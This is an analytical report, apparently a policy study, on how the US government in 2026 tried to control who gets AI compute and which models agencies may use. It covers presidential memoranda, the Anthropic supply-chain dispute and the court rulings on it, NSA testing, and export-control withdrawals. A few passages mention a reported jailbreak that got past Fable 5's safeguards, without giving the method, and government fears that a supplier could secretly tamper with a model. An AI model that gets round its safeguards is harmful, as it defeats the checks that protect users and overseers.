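| The Pentagon's AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Requested for 2027 |
| The Pentagon's "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" | $4.2 billion | Wholly dependent on a separate budget bill |

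The two Pentagon figures may overlap. "Sovereign" in the smaller one means that the government owns and controls the compute, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* explains. All of the smaller sum was to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The administration had hoped to get about $350 billion for defence from such a bill. But Lackey's *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) reports that senior Republicans on the committees that write the spending bills opposed the idea. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he discloses that the company would benefit from more spending.

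He also points out that the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money that June, mostly for defence, but set none aside for the AI software that Trump had just told agencies to adopt. The war with Iran had drained the accounts that usually fund such software, so a military command that wanted AI had to weigh it against training and maintenance.

The services are acquiring their own computing power without waiting for the AI Arsenal. The Naval Postgraduate School launched an Nvidia supercomputer in July for work that includes weather modelling and cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). The Army received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas, and in June it was moving ahead with data centres, manufacturing upgrades and other projects (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). The AI Arsenal was still only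 a request, so neither service was defying anyone. But any machine they install before a central office asks for control of it will already have a host, staff and users.

### A roadmap without a map-reader

In NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI for national security, Trump gave two White House officials 90 days to produce a roadmap to ensure that every part of the national security enterprise had "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The officials were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They had to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA. The clause does not name the CIA, although it lets the two officials consult other agencies.

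The memorandum does not define "adequate", which is the hardest part of the problem. The signals agency and the mapping agency could both accept that every agency needs adequate compute and still claim the same 1,000 chips, and the clause does not let Kratsios move chips from one agency to another. The roadmap should mainly contain new capacity, namely high-security data centres and a test range for AI. Building more would make disputes rarer, but Congress would have to fund it.

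OMB has more influence, because it reviews each agency's budget request before the president sends it to Congress. The savings clause of NSPM-11 protects this role as well as the legal powers of agency heads. OMB could use the roadmap to approve one agency's data centre and reject another's. This would give it real power over funding, but only once a year and mostly for computers that have not been built yet.

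The roadmap was due on 3 September, but no public version had appeared by early December. Kratsios and OMB may still have finished it on time, since the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it and a plan for secret data centres would probably be classified. On 17 August the White House published a broader strategy for national security technology. MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* describes a document that sets research priorities and directs agencies to "complement rather than compete with private sector investment". The strategy promises more detailed plans for particular technologies but does not divide up compute.

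NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to start joint exchanges of data and models by 3 October. Agencies would be able to access these from several separate secure networks and use them for common tasks. If the NSA trains a model to translate a rare language, another agency's mapping analysts could use it on place names without building their own. This spares the second agency the cost of training, which can be large, but the agency still needs chips to run the model. An agency with few chips might be unable to use many of the models in the exchange.

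The order to create the exchanges applies only where "consistent with applicable authorities". An agency could argue, sometimes correctly, that its legal duty to protect sources forbids it to share certain data. Agencies will probably start by contributing data they don't mind sharing.

### Orders about security

A week after NSPM-11, Trump gave a different committee much stronger powers over the same computers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, the computers and networks that handle classified, military and intelligence work. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee's members are the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the head of the NSA, all represented by their senior technology or security officials. A National Security Council staff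 member chairs it.

Agencies that own or operate such systems "shall comply" with the committee's directives. If the committee knows of or reasonably suspects a threat, it can order an agency to take "any lawful action" in running the system to protect it. In an emergency, the head of the NSA can give such orders alone, and his orders also cover systems that a company runs for an agency. A commentator in Nextgov/FCW's *NSPM-12* (2026) contrasts this with the vague deadlines and legal loopholes that officials usually look for in such documents.

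If spies find a flaw in the software that runs the signals agency's data centre, the committee could order the agency to fix the flaw, disconnect the data centre from other networks or, it seems, shut it down until the repair is finished. If the mapping agency wants 1,000 of the data centre's chips, the committee cannot order the signals agency to hand them over, because its orders must serve to protect the system. It might still affect the supply indirectly, since strict rules for cloud services could leave agencies only one or two data centres where they may run secret work, and they would all have to queue there.

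Agencies probably accept binding orders on security more readily than orders on chips, because a weakness in one network can let an intruder into the others. In Alonso and colleagues' terms, coordination matters a great deal for security, and local conditions matter less. With chips, one agency's gain is usually another's loss.

The committee also has weaknesses seen in earlier cases. NSPM-12 does not specify what happens if members disagree, and it lets the committee revise its own operating procedures. A procedural rule on disagreements gave the members of AFSA's council vetoes. The NSA supplies the committee's staff and offices, so an operating agency has a large part in running the central body, as the Air Force did in Omaha. But the memorandum also reduced the power of the NSA's director, who could previously issue lasting directives on his own authority. He can now issue only emergency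 directives, and the committee decides which of his earlier ones to keep and reissues them as its own.

The CIA is not a member of the committee (CNSS) and can only recommend people to advise its members, but it has more say over the rules for its cloud. The memorandum tells the committee to collect recommended security settings from the companies that host national security systems, except those supporting the most tightly restricted intelligence work. For the commercial cloud that the CIA provides to other agencies, however, the treatment is "subject to negotiation between the CIA and the CNSS". This provision appears in a passage about settings, so it may not free the CIA from the committee's other directives. Negotiation also has a practical justification, since a badly written rule could interrupt work at every agency that uses the service. Still, this cloud is the intelligence agencies'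 main shared source of compute, and it is the only service whose treatment the memorandum leaves to negotiation.

A broad savings clause covers everything else. Nobody carrying out the memorandum may "impede the conduct or support" of Pentagon or intelligence activities. An agency ordered to shut down a data centre during an operation would cite this clause. The committee could answer that a hacked data centre would impede operations even more, and the White House would then have to settle the dispute.

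The memorandum also links the two efforts at one point by requiring the committee to coordinate with those writing the compute roadmap on a report about how civilian agencies, such as the State Department, should get cloud services for secret work. The report was due by 10 September. Each agency must also keep a yearly list of its national security systems and let the NSA see it. The list must include the number of systems but need not include the number of chips or what they are used for, so even a complete set of lists would not show a central office where spare compute is.

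### Sharing supercomputers by the hour

The Pentagon has divided time on shared supercomputers for more than thirty years through its High Performance Computing Modernization Program. The programme buys the machines, and Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories and centres host them. Scientists use them for problems such as the airflow around a new aircraft. An Army research centre manages the programme, so here too an operating agency houses the central body.

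The programme has usually set aside between a quarter and a third of the computing time for a few large projects that it selects in a Pentagon-wide competition. The Army, Navy, Air Force and smaller defence agencies get fixed shares of the rest. Each decides which of its own projects get the hours, so the central office does not have to weigh a Navy project on submarine noise against an Army one on armour. The scheduler tracks how many hours each project uses. A project that runs out can normally continue only in a background queue, which uses leftover time.

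There is also an urgent class of jobs that goes ahead of all ordinary work. The programme has to approve a project for this class, so a user can't get priority merely by calling a job urgent. This settles in advance who gets priority, which the signals agency and the compute office would otherwise have to fight over when an emergency began.

In Europe, access to shared supercomputers depends on funding as well as rules. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that the European Union runs with member countries, buys supercomputers with national partners. It owns the largest ones, including LUMI in Finland, but a national centre operates each of them. Under its 2021 regulation, EuroHPC can pay up to half the cost of a top machine and up to 35% of the purchase price of a medium-sized one. The Union's share of the computing time must match its share of the costs, so a host country that wants more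 time for its own scientists has to pay more.

The host must send EuroHPC a yearly audit report on how it used the time. The European Court of Auditors also checks EuroHPC every year, but mainly examines the accounts and whether payments were legal. There is therefore little public evidence that users in either programme get their shares, although the scheduler's records would make a large breach hard to hide.

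A yearly share gives a central office little protection in a crisis. Suppose the office owned half of a year's time on the 10,000 chips. The signals agency could give it no chips for ten days and about 5,140 a day for the other 355, and still keep its promise. To protect the mapping job, the agreement would need a daily minimum or a rule on who may suspend the job.

Computing time is also easier to share among scientists than among intelligence agencies. These programmes succeed partly because their users can wait, since a climate scientist whose job starts a week late has usually lost only a week. Scientists can publish what they used the time for, so a rival can complain, whereas the signals agency can keep its reasons secret.

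| Power over the compute | Roadmap's authors under NSPM-11 | Security committee under NSPM-12 | Pentagon supercomputing programme | EuroHPC, over its largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how it is used | Not in the memorandum | Partly: security reports and lists of systems | Yes: hours used by each project | Yes: a yearly audit report |
| Fund or defund it | Partly: OMB reviews budget requests | No | Yes: buys the machines | Partly: pays up to half |
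| Assign its tasks | No | No | Partly: large projects and urgent jobs | Partly: its own share of time |
| Halt it | No | Yes, to protect a system | Partly: by withholding hours | Only jobs in its own share |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | No | No | No: the hosts employ them | No: the hosts employ them |

The supercomputing programme and EuroHPC can assign tasks because they paid for the machines and agreed each user's share before installation. The Pentagon could write similar terms for the AI Arsenal if Congress funds it. Doing the same for chips an agency already has would mean taking some of its computing capacity away.

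### Borrowing from companies in an emergency

Private companies own far more AI compute than the government does. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access in a national emergency. This resembles the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines pledge aircraft in exchange for peacetime business. According to Edwards, a Pentagon official told reporters that the AI Arsenal fits the Action Plan, but the Arsenal would involve buying machines rather than getting priority access to those that companies operate.

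Without an agreement, the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which lapses unless Congress renews it. One part of the act helps industry produce more through purchases and other financial support. Trump relied on this part in April 2026, when he issued two determinations covering electricity grids and large-scale energy projects. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) discusses these determinations in connection with data centres. Another part lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. This part covers services as well as goods, so it could probably apply to rented computing time.

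A government order under that part carries one of two ratings. A company must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones, so the signals agency could get its chips ahead of a bank. If both agencies' orders have the same rating, the Commerce Department's rules require the company to fill the one due first or, if both are due on the same day, the one it received first. In the dispute over 10,000 chips, both jobs are due to start the same morning, and the mapping agency ordered weeks ago. If the chips belonged to a cloud company, the mapping agency would get them first unless an official gave the emergency a higher rating.

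Secrecy limits the usefulness of borrowed chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer explains that an ordinary commercial data centre can't take top-secret work and that companies can't quickly upgrade one to do so. An airliner, by contrast, can carry soldiers the day after it is called up. Borrowed chips would at first help only with unclassified work, such as analysing commercial satellite pictures, though that might free secure chips for other work. To borrow chips for secret work, the Pentagon would have to pay companies to build secure rooms in advance and keep them ready.

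The companies also have little compute to spare. By May 2026, Anthropic had suffered outages and sometimes rationed its service at busy hours. An emergency claim on such a company would take compute from hospitals, banks and perhaps other government agencies that use the same cloud. The airlines' contracts set out in advance how many aircraft the government may take at each stage. A compute agreement would need similar limits, because companies would otherwise have reason to resist signing it.

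### Who would get the 10,000 chips today?

The signals agency would almost certainly keep the chips, at least for the first few days. It has the building, the staff and the passwords, and there is no compute office to order it to share. Kratsios and OMB could promise the mapping agency its own data centre in a few years. The security committee would have no grounds to act. The Director of National Intelligence could say that his power to direct the tasking of collection and analysis covers the dispute. But the law allows separate arrangements for the Pentagon, and a legal dispute over whether "tasking" includes chips could continue long after the emergency ended.

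The real counterparts of these two agencies, the NSA and the NGA, both belong to the Pentagon, so Defense Secretary Hegseth could order the 9,000–1,000 split himself. The mapping agency's director would have to decide whether 1,000 chips were worth asking him for, and Hegseth might reasonably prefer not to interrupt the emergency work. If the CIA needed the chips instead, only the president or somebody acting for him could give orders to both agencies. Wiles's decision about the NSA and Anthropic suggests that such questions reach the chief of staff when an agency cares enough about them.

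| Where the chips are | Who could settle the dispute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The signals agency's own data centre | Their common superior | The signals agency keeps all 10,000 until someone overrules it |
| A secure cloud that the signals agency rents | Their common superior, or the company if both hold rated orders | The signals agency, unless the mapping agency has an order of its own |
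| An Energy Department laboratory | The Energy Department | Whoever has the earlier agreement, if the laboratory's own work can wait |
| The Pentagon's shared supercomputers | The central programme | The emergency, if the programme approves it as urgent |

The mapping agency would probably do better to look for other chips than to fight for these. Venado's 2,560 processors would be just enough for a job that needs 2,000, if the software runs on them and the Energy Department agrees to postpone most of the machine's other work for a month.

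## What happens when the centre orders agencies to use, test or drop an AI model?

An agency with enough chips still needs permission to run a particular model. In 2026 the White House and the Pentagon tried to control which models agencies could use, mainly by ordering them to stop using Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Officials also invited AI companies to submit new models for testing, made Anthropic withdraw two models, and asked two companies to pause part of their research. Agencies answer to the president, but companies can refuse a request or challenge an order in court, so the reactions of agencies and companies are different kinds of evidence.

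### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

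Pentagon officials argued that the government should decide which lawful missions the military carries out, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. That would have given a private firm a say in military decisions during a battle. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

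Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

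On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the company's limits on its use. The threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the military needs Claude but also that Claude is too risky to use.

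Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

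### Civilian agencies obeyed within days

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and internal State Department instructions were "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed the models, and the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that used them.

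The agencies obeyed more quickly than those in most of the earlier cases, but they gave up very little. They could switch to another company's chatbot, and none of them depended on Claude for what Wilson would call a critical task. Most of the agency heads also owed their jobs to the president. None of them is known to have objected, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if one had.

The order lasted less than a month before Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended it on 26 March, along with Hegseth's contractor ban and one of his two designations. In August she ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic. She did not rule against five others on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. Trump had therefore got agencies to act before anyone had established that his order was legal.

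Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown it clearly enough. She left open whether a president can ever tell agencies to drop a supplier, so a future order with better legal grounds might survive.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Lin ruled against the Pentagon on one designation on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

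| | Lin's ruling, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit's ruling, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

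Under the second law, a supplier is a risk if it may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse some tasks, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct because the law lists it alongside sabotage and malicious changes. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor as a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review adds that an ordinary software company might qualify because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

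The different wording explains why the designations had different outcomes in court, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while granting it security clearances. Officials called the company untrustworthy only after the argument became public. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court saw the dispute as a failed contract negotiation. It noted that the Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during its years of public campaigning for AI safety, and had kept trying to do business with it.

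The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. But the Pentagon was using installed copies of Claude, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or disable them. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might secretly tamper with the next version before delivering it.

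This second argument is stronger, because a buyer can easily miss a hidden fault in a model. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, and the appeals court was much more willing to leave that judgement to Hegseth.

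On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

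The appeals court's ruling still stood in late November. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint covers more than the two limits in the court record, although he may have meant the company's earlier terms.

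### The NSA and a banned supplier

On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had given it to only about 40 organisations. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the Pentagon were using Mythos too. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters covered the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

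Later reporting supports it, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's report that Susie Wiles decided to let the NSA keep using Mythos. The nearest thing to an official reply came in May, when Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling because the model could find and repair weaknesses.

The six-month phase-out does not fully explain the NSA's use of Mythos. The phase-out gave the Pentagon time to replace products it already relied on, and the military used Claude during the Iran war in this period. But Anthropic announced Mythos only on 7 April, so the NSA was adopting a new product from a supplier that its own department was removing. Lin had suspended one of the designations by then, but the other was still in force.

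Even so, the NSA was probably not defying anyone, since Wiles approved. Hegseth's ban did not stop an agency that had a strong need and support from above. Finding flaws in software is close to the centre of the NSA's work, whereas a chatbot was a convenience for most Treasury staff. The NSA tried harder than the Treasury to keep the models, as Wilson's theory would predict.

The exception made the Pentagon's case harder to defend. Axios noted that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Lin later took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that letting specialists use one model to look for software flaws is less dangerous than building Claude into weapons and command systems.

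### Exceptions that agency heads grant themselves

In June Trump gave the national security agencies a more general rule. Under section 3 of NSPM-11, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The memorandum names no company, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with AI firms that want to limit how the government uses their products.

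The Secretary of Defense applies the rule to Pentagon systems, the Director of National Intelligence to the intelligence agencies' systems, and other agency heads to their own. As written, this gives the Director a new power to tell an intelligence agency to end a contract. But he can use it only as far as existing law permits, and the memorandum's savings clause applies here too.

The same officials can grant waivers of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but the advisers do not have to approve it. Suppose the signals agency obtained a waiver on the first day of its ten-day emergency so that it could use a banned company's model. The report would not be due until 20 days after the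 emergency ended.

This is still better for the centre than having no record. An agency head who must sign every report may hesitate to grant a waiver just for convenience, and the advisers could notice if one agency relied heavily on waivers and take the matter to the president. NSPM-11 does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver when the year ends, so a temporary exception could continue indefinitely.

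NSPM-11 is also meant to prevent the danger that Michael first described. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. An installed copy fits this wording much better than a hosted model, so the rule could also make agencies more independent of the centre.

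### Who tests new models

On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for testing new AI models. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, are to develop a secret benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models the programme covers.

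Horizon reports that some people were surprised by how small a role the order gave the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers and had tested models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The order only requires consultation with the centre's parent agency on the benchmark and on how companies will share their models.

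OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the testing and asked the government to give the Commerce Department's centre a larger role. They had good reason to be wary of the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that finds a dangerous ability while testing a model might want to use that ability. Foreign customers might also distrust a product that an American spy agency had tested before release.

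But the NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other part of the government, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about foreign attackers. Its partners were less prepared, since the Treasury had done little work on AI policy before 2026 and CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year. They will struggle to check the NSA's conclusions, so the NSA will probably have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the programme, even where it shares the formal authority.

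In June, the NSA's AI Security Center was reportedly working on tests with the Commerce Department's centre. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA had a key role in the new programme, and that its deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. Officials were still withholding details of the testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested, or whether any company has refused.

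The White House still presents its relationship with AI companies as cooperation. When it announced another executive order and the industry's safety accord on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Yet The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed officials expected early access to their models whether or not the law required it. They had seen the government take a model off the market that June.

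### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

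Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, and in AI the department had previously used them mainly for chips and chipmaking machines. Horizon describes the June order as a restriction on foreign access to a model. It is less clear why Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, but a company with millions of customers may be unable to check all their nationalities in a few days, in which case an export rule could have much the same effect as a recall.

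The government thought it had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted officials. If the method had let foreign hackers use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in American networks, waiting for a full investigation could have been harmful. A withdrawal also does less harm if it comes soon after release, before many customers depend on the model.

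Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The government had given no evidence or details, so outsiders could not judge which side was right. The Cairo Review's greater concern was that companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seemed to be improvising, and that nobody had settled who was entitled to decide whether a model was safe to release. Customers who fear sudden withdrawals may also turn to downloadable models, many of them Chinese, which Washington cannot recall.

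Lawfare's article argues that these events amount to a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The article also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to, so no order was needed.

### A request to stop research

In early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes and secure websites. Any further work would be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The companies themselves had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

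The NSA has an obvious reason for caution. If a weakness became known before anyone could repair it, criminals and foreign governments could read private messages or forge digital signatures. Replacing a widely used code can take years. A small team would leak less, and a pause would give the government time to protect its own networks. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could benefit if a weakness stayed secret longer than repairs required.

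The companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If two American companies stop, others may find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. This is a good argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks while the government makes urgent repairs.

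In December, it was too early to call the outcome a refusal. The companies had accepted the NSA's concern about secrecy and done part of what it wanted, and the two sides could still agree on more.

### What made agencies and companies comply

The export-control order had immediate effect because ignoring it would have been illegal, and because Anthropic could comply with a single act that officials could easily check. The cryptography request had no reported legal force. A research pause would also be much harder to define or verify, since it is unclear where cryptography ends and ordinary mathematics or security work begins. For both reasons, the companies could easily offer something else instead.

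Legal force cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. Delaying a release may have been easier for the company than abandoning research. It may also have expected an order if it refused, in which case the threat of export controls influenced its decision. Companies can behave as though a licensing law existed even if Congress has not passed one.

The designation of Anthropic was a powerful penalty but a poor way to get what the Pentagon wanted. The company estimated that the designation and the related bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and it still kept its two limits. Hegseth could exclude Claude from his department, but doing so did not get him the model on his own terms. He did not try to use the Defense Production Act, which might have come closer to achieving that, although nobody knows whether the courts would have let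 him use it to rewrite a company's conditions.

| Power | Trump's February order, over agencies | NSPM-11, over agencies | Testing programme, over companies | Export controls, over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how the model is used | No | Partly: written reports of waivers | Partly: models that developers submit | No |
| Fund or defund it | Partly: ended purchases until a court intervened | Partly: agencies must end some contracts | No | No |
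| Assign its tasks | No | No | No | No |
| Halt it | Yes at civilian agencies, for about a month; only partly at the Pentagon | Partly: agency heads can grant waivers | No | Yes: two models for 19 days |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | Yes, for most agency heads | No | No | No |

Every measure that worked in 2026 stopped something. None let officials decide which agency should get a model first or how that agency should use it, and none made a company supply a model on terms it had refused. Even the power to stop is incomplete, because an agency with its own installed copy of Fable 5 could have kept running it throughout those 19 days unless somebody with authority over the agency had also told it to stop.
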